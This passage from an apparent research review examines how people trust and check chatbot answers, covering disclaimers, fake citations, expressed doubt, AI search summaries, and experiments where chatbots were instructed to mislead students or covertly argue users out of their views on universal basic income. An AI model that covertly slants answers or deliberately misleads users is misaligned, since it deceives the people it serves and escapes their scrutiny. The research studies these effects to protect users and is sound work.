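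Customers in the bookshop had read that the chatbot would promote some books, but knowing its motive was not enough for them to resist it. They may have lacked a way to argue back. A chatbot that attacks people's views on immigration gives them something to argue against, and in the two experiments where warnings or disclosures produced more argument, persuasion also fell. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has little to argue with, and a writing assistant finishes the sentence before the writer can object. Flattery is even harder to resist by arguing, because few people argue with a chatbot that takes their side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is evidence against this explanation, since their disclosure showed no sign of working differently on people who already supported the policy and so had less to dispute.

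Some of the disagreement may come from sample size. The bookshop experiment could reliably detect only cuts of about a quarter or more in the persuading chatbot's effect, and the cuts that DiGiuseppe and Robison found were about that size. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people see a chatbot and how far it influences them, but the gap is small for one of their two measures of influence. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, and their trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, but the two effects are nearly the same size. The gap is clearer for the other measure, making amends, which the warnings barely changed.

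The conflicting results on trust are easier to reconcile, because a person can decide that one chatbot is pushing an agenda and still think well of the technology. Ibrahim and colleagues measured trust in the chatbot people had just used, which fell, while Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI as a whole, which hardly changed. DiGiuseppe and Robison found the same difference within a single experiment.

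### What a mistake costs when people find out

People who discover a mistake have evidence that an answer was wrong, not just a warning that it might be. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this discovery matters. In the largest of their first three experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Some then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, while others received only a one-line hint. With some students, the chatbot argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and with others it argued for the wrong one each time. In the fifth, it tried to talk every student out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% sure of.

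| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students never learned the right answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce students' trust in the chatbot when nobody pointed them out, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. The 67% is just as worrying, because students who had confirmed that the chatbot was right four times gave up a correct answer more often than students who had confirmed nothing. Lee and See's theory implies this danger, in which a source earns trust on what people can check and then misleads them about something else.

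In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the chatbot that had misled them as incorrect more often than the helpful one, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Yet it persuaded 89% of them in the last conversation, compared with 90% for the helpful one. These students were initially unsure of the answer to the final question, so they had less reason to resist persuasion.

Even with feedback, students could not tell whether a chatbot's errors were accidental or deliberate. Those whose chatbot had been wrong every time rated honest error (5.7 out of 7) and deliberate instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they saw that the chatbot was untrustworthy but did not know whether it lacked ability or integrity. The difference affects what they should do next, because a slanted chatbot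 errs in the same direction each time, whereas errors from a lack of ability go in all directions.

Jones and colleagues asked questions with right answers that could be revealed within minutes. Political and historical questions often have no such answer, so people who read slanted accounts of them are more like the students who received no feedback.

### How slowly confidence returns

Before chatbots became common, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust in an AI adviser rose as people watched it perform well, but dropped in the next task whenever relying on it had backfired. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how long such a drop lasts. People saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a stated level of confidence, and bet up to ten cents on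 whether they had judged the answer correctly. For most of the game, the system was right about 70% of the time and its stated confidence was a fair guide to whether it was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but given with high confidence.

Afterwards this group bet about 5 cents a time, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the bad run. Bets stayed low through the 45 normal answers that followed. In a version that varied the length of the bad run, a single confident error had no clear effect, and runs longer than five hardly lowered bets further. Bad answers about maths also lowered bets on trivia, and vice versa, though by less than they lowered bets on the same topic.

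People were betting on their own judgement, so a low bet could mean that they no longer knew when to believe the system, rather than that they thought it was wrong. Those who saw the bad run of five answers judged less accurately, with 78% correct compared with 89% in the group that never saw it. They had good reason to distrust the system during that run, but their distrust lowered their earnings per question over the next 45 answers, even though the system had recovered.

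A single mistake may do less harm than people expect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, who tended to find a wrong answer marked "high confidence" much worse than one marked "low confidence". One said of such an error, "I would probably not use AI again." But when Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine, confidence labels and sources affected ratings only until people learned whether the answer was correct. These people saw one answer and had nothing at stake, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues' players lost money on five answers in a row.

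Users' own accounts are also mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said encountering hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of the 31% had apparently never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. Many of those whose trust did not change may have already expected errors.

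### Whether bias costs more than error

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, come closest to directly comparing how different kinds of error affect trust. They showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, and in another it invented a research paper. In the third it followed a stereotype, suggesting nursing or teaching to Alice after she said she liked solving problems. Alice spotted the error each time, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. People were more willing to trust the chatbot in future after the reservation error than after the invented paper or the stereotype.

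This fits the idea that a lapse of integrity damages trust more than a lapse of ability, but it does not show that bias generally does more damage than error. The invented paper was also an error, and it too reduced trust more than the wrong time did. The three faults also differed in seriousness, since a wrong reservation time is a nuisance while a stereotype about women's careers is an insult. The bias was also unlike the editorialising in a slanted news summary. A better test would give people a factual error and a political slant of similar consequence, reveal both, and measure how they used the next answer.

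### Advisers that carry an organisation's name

Many people get AI answers through an airline, a hospital or an employer rather than a chatbot company. Blanchard and colleagues call these systems organisation-backed advisers, and in a 2026 paper they review 18 studies that bear on whether users notice when such an adviser hallucinates. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as searching for a product or answering a quiz with a chatbot's help, because direct studies of real advisers are rare.

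A company's brand could make its chatbot's errors harder to notice. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has good reason to think the airline has checked the answer, and the airline may advertise the chatbot as reliable while warning in small print that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that such marketing can suppress the doubt a disclaimer should raise, though they cite no experiment that has measured the effect of the two together.

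Courts and regulators have held organisations responsible for misleading claims by or about their chatbots, rather than leaving the risk to users. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay for marketing a chatbot as the equal of a human lawyer without evidence, and the company paid $193,000.

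General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. More specific help looks better, since in one study short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. An airline could say, for instance, that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong. None of the 18 studies compared different kinds of content, so it is unclear whether passengers already check answers about refund rules more carefully than answers about baggage.

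## Experiments on matching reliance to accuracy

Passengers who start to doubt everything an airline's chatbot writes will catch more of its mistakes, but they will also doubt correct refund deadlines. To test whether a warning, label or list of sources helps, researchers have to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. They also have to look at what people do after rejecting an answer.

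### Why less overreliance can leave people worse off

The rates of overreliance and underreliance are:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 of which are right. Whenever she rejects an answer, she works out her own and is right half the time. She then reads a disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes, and becomes more careful.

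| | Before the disclaimer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 28 |
| Rejected questions she then gets right | 5 | 14 |
| Total correct | 81 | 78 |

With the disclaimer, the user rejects six more wrong answers and so gains three correct answers, but she also rejects 12 more right answers and so loses six. She ends up with three fewer correct answers, yet a researcher who measured only overreliance would call the disclaimer a success. If the user had accepted every answer, she would have scored 80.

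The disclaimer made the user more likely to reject answers, both right and wrong, but no better at telling them apart. If each acceptance counts as a "yes", her d′ is about 1.1 both before and after the disclaimer.

Whether that helps depends on how well she does without the chatbot. If she could look up every rejected answer and always find the right one, the disclaimer would raise her total from 86 to 92. It also depends on how often the chatbot is right. With the same rates of overreliance and underreliance as in the first table, her totals would be:

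| Right answers per 100 | Total before the disclaimer | Total after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56 | 60 |
| 80 | 81 | 78 |
| 95 | 93 | 87 |

Her extra caution gives her more correct answers only when the chatbot is right less than two-thirds of the time. This matters for nearly all the experiments below, because researchers often make the AI wrong about half the time to collect enough errors to study. Anything that makes people more cautious will look better in such an experiment than it would with a system that is usually right. However, counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine might sensibly accept fewer correct answers overall in exchange for fewer dangerous errors.

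### Longer answers and fuller explanations

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the information in those probabilities reaches the reader. They gave 301 Americans 40 quiz questions each, with answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

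The researchers scored these judgements in two ways. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If people are 90% sure of each of ten answers and six are right, the gap for that group of answers is 30 points. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

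The models' own probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information about which answers were likely to be wrong. People also had a much larger calibration error than the models, mainly because of overconfidence on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this overconfidence. Many were hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

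The researchers varied the length of the explanations from a median of about 100 words down to a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted the long explanations most, but these did not make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the single sentence). Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it.

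Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with explanations as well as how confident they felt. They asked 308 Americans eight hard, two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered first, and was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

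| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Total correct, AI right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Total correct, if AI were right 80% of the time | 58% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

The last row applies the rates in the first two rows to a more accurate system. People often accepted wrong answers, partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own. The differences between the columns are therefore more useful than the rates.

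Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and less likely to want to ask more. 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came without explanation or sources, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

### Citations, and what happens when they are fake

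Sources were the only addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If the system were right 80% of the time, though, explanations alone would do slightly better than sources alone, because there would be fewer wrong answers for sources to help people reject. At that accuracy, someone who accepted every answer would do better than all four groups.

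People opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases, so reading the sources may account for only part of their effect. In written comments, 45 participants said they overruled Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. Another 29 said they rejected answers that had no sources, which can mean rejecting correct answers. The sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and showed them its replies with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the replies less.

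Participants decided for themselves whether to check, and those who already doubted a reply had more reason to. Distrust may therefore have led to checking, although checking could also have lowered trust by exposing the random citations. Ding and colleagues began from the idea that people check less on those they trust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found the same problem in a representative US sample. People trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but links and citations raised their trust in it, even when the links were wrong or invented.

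The three studies are consistent if citations both let users check an answer and serve as a sign of its quality. Good sources help the minority who open them. Sources of any kind, even fake or irrelevant ones, reassure everyone else that the answer is probably sound. A company could therefore raise trust in its chatbot by adding links without making its answers more accurate.

Contradictions within an answer seem to be a more reliable warning, since people don't have to open anything to see them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted these wrong answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. But there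 were only three such cases, all of which arose by chance, so the difference may have come from the questions rather than the contradictions. The researchers also thought that most people would notice contradictions in these short texts, but people may miss them in longer or more technical ones.

### Answers that express doubt

People rely much more on an AI's answers when it sounds sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 96% of trivia answers that began "I am certain it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the unqualified "I would answer it's".

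In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The higher accuracy is better evidence of improvement than the fall in agreement alone, since agreeing less often could have made their results worse.

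Expressing doubt helps most on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues created versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's calibration and AUC both improved.

Yet on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, matching the wording to the model's probability did not make them more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but knew too little physics or history to improve on it. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

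*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the importance of expressing doubt in the right place. In the study, 210 people read conversations in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place on a board the person couldn't see. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece. When they saw only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

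Another group saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves. This group accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still 74% of right ones. But the researchers had added the doubts themselves, knowing which moves were wrong, and no real system has that knowledge. When they based the doubts on the model's own uncertainty, which only weakly predicted its mistakes, the doubts could do more harm than good. The models also rarely raised doubts unprompted, asking for clarification after 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model.

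Highlighting individual words to show the model's confidence has not worked well so far. Li and Aral found that it made people less willing to trust and share an answer, whether the confidence shown was high or low. People may take any mark on a text as a sign that something is wrong with it. If so, highlighting would make them more suspicious of everything, much as the invented disclaimer did.

### A test of disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

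*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such measures in an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They gave an answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group got the advice unaltered. A second also got a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the words generated with lower confidence highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got an argument that led to an answer without stating it.

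The two-stage design makes reliance easier to identify. Someone who gives the AI's answer may have thought of it independently, so Bo and colleagues counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. These are the results for the logic questions:

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Good ÷ bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
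| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues call the last column the appropriate reliance ratio. A value of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. All three interventions made people follow bad advice less often, but people who saw the highlighting or had to infer the answer also seemed to follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly.

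The evidence for the disclaimer's success is weak. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times, because they scored the jar estimates in three ways, and only one test was significant. Chance alone would produce a difference that large 4% of the time, so one such result in 12 tests would not be surprising. The result also comes from only two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jar estimates.

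The ratio can also be misleading. In the invented example, it rises from 1.36 to 2.00 even though the number of correct answers falls. Following bad advice less often raises the ratio, but the ratio doesn't account for how often the advice is good or how well people answer without it.

None of the measures significantly improved people's final answers. On the logic questions, participants got 36% right on their own and 46% right after reading the advice. Since half the advice was right, they would have got about 50% by always following it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have reached 62%.

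People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes similar overconfidence in an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. People who used an AI on comparable logic problems improved their scores by about three points but overestimated those scores by about four.

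### Making people think before they accept

Asking people to think about an answer is more demanding than reminding them to verify it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people in Britain and the United States. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, including condensing a news article into a brief and finding the main themes in app reviews. The researchers put a mistake, such as a missing or irrelevant step, into three of the plans, and each mistake carried over into the draft.

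Before giving a final opinion, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Participants did the exercises after reading the draft and forming a first opinion, so the exercises could prompt them to reconsider that opinion but not to think independently beforehand.

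People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered failures, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the group without an exercise, the opposite of the unadjusted result. They conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but the study provides little evidence that either exercise works better than none.

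Participants found it more helpful to consider failures, but the group that did so accepted faulty work most often. Their preferences therefore would not have helped a designer choose between the exercises either.

### Putting the evidence next to the answer

If people seldom open links, a designer can put the evidence on the same page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Show me the evidence*. Each of 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open two documents, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

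Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. They told right from wrong far better than the participants in Kim and colleagues' study, who could barely do so even with sources.

The location of the evidence can't explain all of the difference. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment had the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants also knew that their job was to assess the AI, and they had up to five minutes per claim. They could choose to "do more research" without having to do any. Someone who wants a quick answer on a phone doesn't have that much time and hasn't been asked to assess the AI.

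The AI's explanations made people less likely to read the evidence. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation, compared with 55% to 57% with one. In this experiment, that didn't significantly affect how often they used wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations stuck closely to the documents. Some people found the explanations useful for catching mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

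Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names from the documents, and some participants tried to judge reliability in other ways. Several found documents with statistics more credible, even though they didn't know where the figures came from. By that standard, the slanted Port Ellery answer would have seemed more credible because it gave precise percentages for traffic and pollution.

People who know a lot about a subject can check an AI against their own memory. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. The players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then made a final choice. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% as the rounds went on, which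 suggests practice helps.

When one of the AI systems agreed with an expert team's wrong answer, the share of correct suggestions the team failed to take up rose to 64.5%. The teams treated agreement as confirmation, and strong teams were especially prone to this. When players and AI disagreed, the AI systems' stated confidence was close to useless for working out who was right.

### Why a slant is harder to allow for than an error

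Most of these experiments used quizzes, logic problems or puzzles, because researchers can mark the answers. Only a few resembled the way people use AI to follow the news. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, studied search-style answers but mainly measured trust. Warren and colleagues' participants read evidence about public claims, but a professional fact-checker had given a verdict on each one. Ghosh and colleagues included one news summary, but its flaw came from irrelevant steps in the AI's plan, not from a political slant.

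A slanted summary often can't be marked as right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that overreliance is harder to detect in matters such as ethical judgements and life choices, where there is no clear standard of correctness. Similarly, two residents could read every document on the Port Ellery charge and still disagree about whether it has worked, because one cares more about clean air and the other about the shops. Without agreement on which answers are wrong, a researcher cannot calculate an overreliance rate.

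The right response to a slanted answer is also rarely to accept or reject it whole. The figures in the shorter Port Ellery answer are correct, and a reader who threw them out along with the verdict would know less than before. Bo and colleagues' jar task had a measure for such partial acceptance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 500 beans, reads that the AI estimates 800 and settles on 650 has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Researchers can count the beans and work out whether that weight was too high or too low. There is no such count for a resident of Port Ellery who moves halfway towards the chatbot's view.

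Researchers could address this by comparing people who read only the AI answer with people who read all the documents. Suppose those who read the documents rate the charge's success at 55 out of 100 on average, and those who read only the answer rate it at 70. The 15-point gap would roughly measure how much the slant had shifted readers' ratings. Researchers couldn't tell from the gap which individuals had relied too much on the answer, since some well-informed residents would also give the charge 70. But they could test whether adding a warning or a list of sources to the answer brought the average closer to 55. A warning that pushed it down to 40 would count as a failure.

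The cues that help people catch errors may also fail against a slant. Every figure in a one-sided answer can warrant high confidence, so neither an expression of doubt nor highlighting would reveal the problem. The links can be real and support each sentence even though the auditor's report isn't among them. The longer Port Ellery answer reports less traffic but also a financial loss and unhappy shopkeepers, while the slanted one leaves out most of what doesn't fit. A reader who distrusts answers that seem contradictory might well prefer the slanted one.

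## Evidence from everyday use

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of one short task whose topic the researchers had chosen. In a long 2026 field experiment, people mostly picked their own topics and kept returning to the same chatbot, as they do in everyday use.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They followed 3,160 people who used it. During the first four weeks, participants did tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in the platform rose slightly.

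For eight weeks from 5 August 2026, 1,422 of the users, chosen at random, had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their earlier view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was told to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted, such as when a user mentioned jobs or taxes. The other users had the unmodified version. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

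The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views on UBI | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased" | 0.120 | 1.28 |

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and none of the interim weekly surveys showed an effect. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by about one percentage point, while the open conversation would have changed it by 21 percentage points.

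### Why so little got through

The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never had such a conversation. After five weeks it had raised UBI with only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Some mentions were too hedged to count as persuasion, and only 44% of the group ever received an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take.

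Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) partly because it comes up naturally when people discuss work and money. Other subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to bring them up. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more. The hidden passages were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and some of their effect may have faded before the final survey.

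Velez and colleagues conclude that short experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force people to discuss politics. This argument is convincing for a hidden campaign on a single issue, but less so for slanted answers to users' own questions, because those users have already raised the subject.

The researchers' own trial in July supports this distinction. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about as much as GPT-4o's default history summaries did in Shu and colleagues' experiment. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, which could be chance, nine weeks after the instructions ended. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks after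 the first measurement, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The trial is rare evidence that a slanted answer can influence people for weeks, although the researchers had not registered it in advance and payment ensured that the conversations took place.

### What the trust question missed

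The hidden arguments changed people's views about a tenth as much as the open ones did, and raised ratings of bias by about a tenth as much. They were therefore about as noticeable as the open arguments, relative to their effect on opinion.

Few people can have noticed much. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations corresponds roughly to a d′ of 0.12, which is close to guessing. A randomly chosen user of the covert version would give a higher bias rating than a randomly chosen user of the unmodified version about 53% of the time. For the open conversation, the figure would be about 82%. Both estimates assume that ratings follow a bell curve. The covert result also includes the 40% of the group who never encountered the subject, so detection among the rest was probably somewhat better.

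The covert group was 0.113 standard deviations less willing to keep using the platform, and less willing by the same amount to recommend it to a friend. Yet their reported trust in it did not measurably change. The estimate was a rise of 0.026, with a margin from −0.035 to 0.087, so trust is unlikely to have fallen as far as willingness to continue did. (The trust comparison used a larger comparison group, so the two results don't match perfectly.)

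One possible reason is that a general trust question covers everything a chatbot does. This chatbot still planned trips and looked up facts as well as before, and a user could be tired of hearing about basic income without doubting its hotel suggestions. A person whose trust has what Lee and See call high specificity might trust the chatbot less only on politics, and their answer to a single question about the whole platform would barely change.

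A company that monitored only trust scores and message counts would therefore have missed the problem, even though its users already found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it. Asking users about bias and future use revealed more, but the changes were small, between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Detecting them took about 2,000 respondents, some of whom had used an unmodified version, and a company that had slanted its chatbot for everyone would have no such group for comparison.

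These ratings also need to be replicated. The researchers added the questions to their plan late in the experiment and treated them as exploratory. The four results only just reached statistical significance after correction for the number of questions.

Participants in the experiment earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which may have kept some who would otherwise have left. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap might have been larger without the payments. The researchers asked participants whether they would continue, but did not observe whether anyone did.

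Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form had mentioned that they might see persuasive information. The weekly surveys asked them about UBI, a hint that ordinary users of a slanted chatbot would not get. These cues may have made them quicker to notice the arguments and harder to persuade. They were also an unusual group. Only about one in 1,600 of the voters invited ended up in the experiment, and 52% of participants were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans.

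### What people click after an AI summary

Browsing records show what people do after reading an AI answer without relying on their memory. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

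Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, which people may treat differently with or without a summary. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of each search, but the researchers do not claim that summaries caused the differences. They collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one analysed. They counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the 1% could be slightly too low.

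An experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gives better evidence of cause. In January and February 2026, Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For a random 374 of them, it also removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A comparison group of 396 saw Google as usual. In searches that would normally produce a summary, the results were:

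| | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

AI summaries cut clicks by about 38%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and report that only about 8% of all clicks came through the summaries' citations. The effect appeared only when the summary was at the top of the page, but Google, not the researchers, chose its position.

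More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Those who lost the summaries were as satisfied with Google as the other group and found information as easily. The summaries changed what people did, but both groups reported about the same level of trust in AI-generated information.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google at about 3 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups, but their trust in AI-generated information was no lower. As in the UBI experiment, people who liked a system less did not report trusting AI less. However, the most dissatisfied participants had probably left before the final survey, and the trust question was about AI in general, not AI Mode.

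### What a click can show about checking

The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 clicks mostly measures how often the AI summary replaced a visit to a website. It does not show that summaries make people check less, because people without a summary often click to get a first answer, not to check one. The fall does mean that fewer people see a second account of the subject, which matters because customer reviews weakened the influence of slanted summaries in the Amazon experiment.

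A person who doesn't click may have recognised the answer, searched again with different words, or asked a colleague. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. AI is only part of the reason, since half of the searches that triggered no summary in Agarwal and Sen's experiment also ended without an outside click.

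Clicking on a summary's own sources is closer to checking it, though people may also click to read more. At the rate Pew found, 1,000 summaries would lead to about ten such clicks. If 60 of those summaries were seriously slanted, the same proportion as in the European audit of chatbots, readers would on average open a source for fewer than one of the 60, unless the slant itself made readers suspicious.

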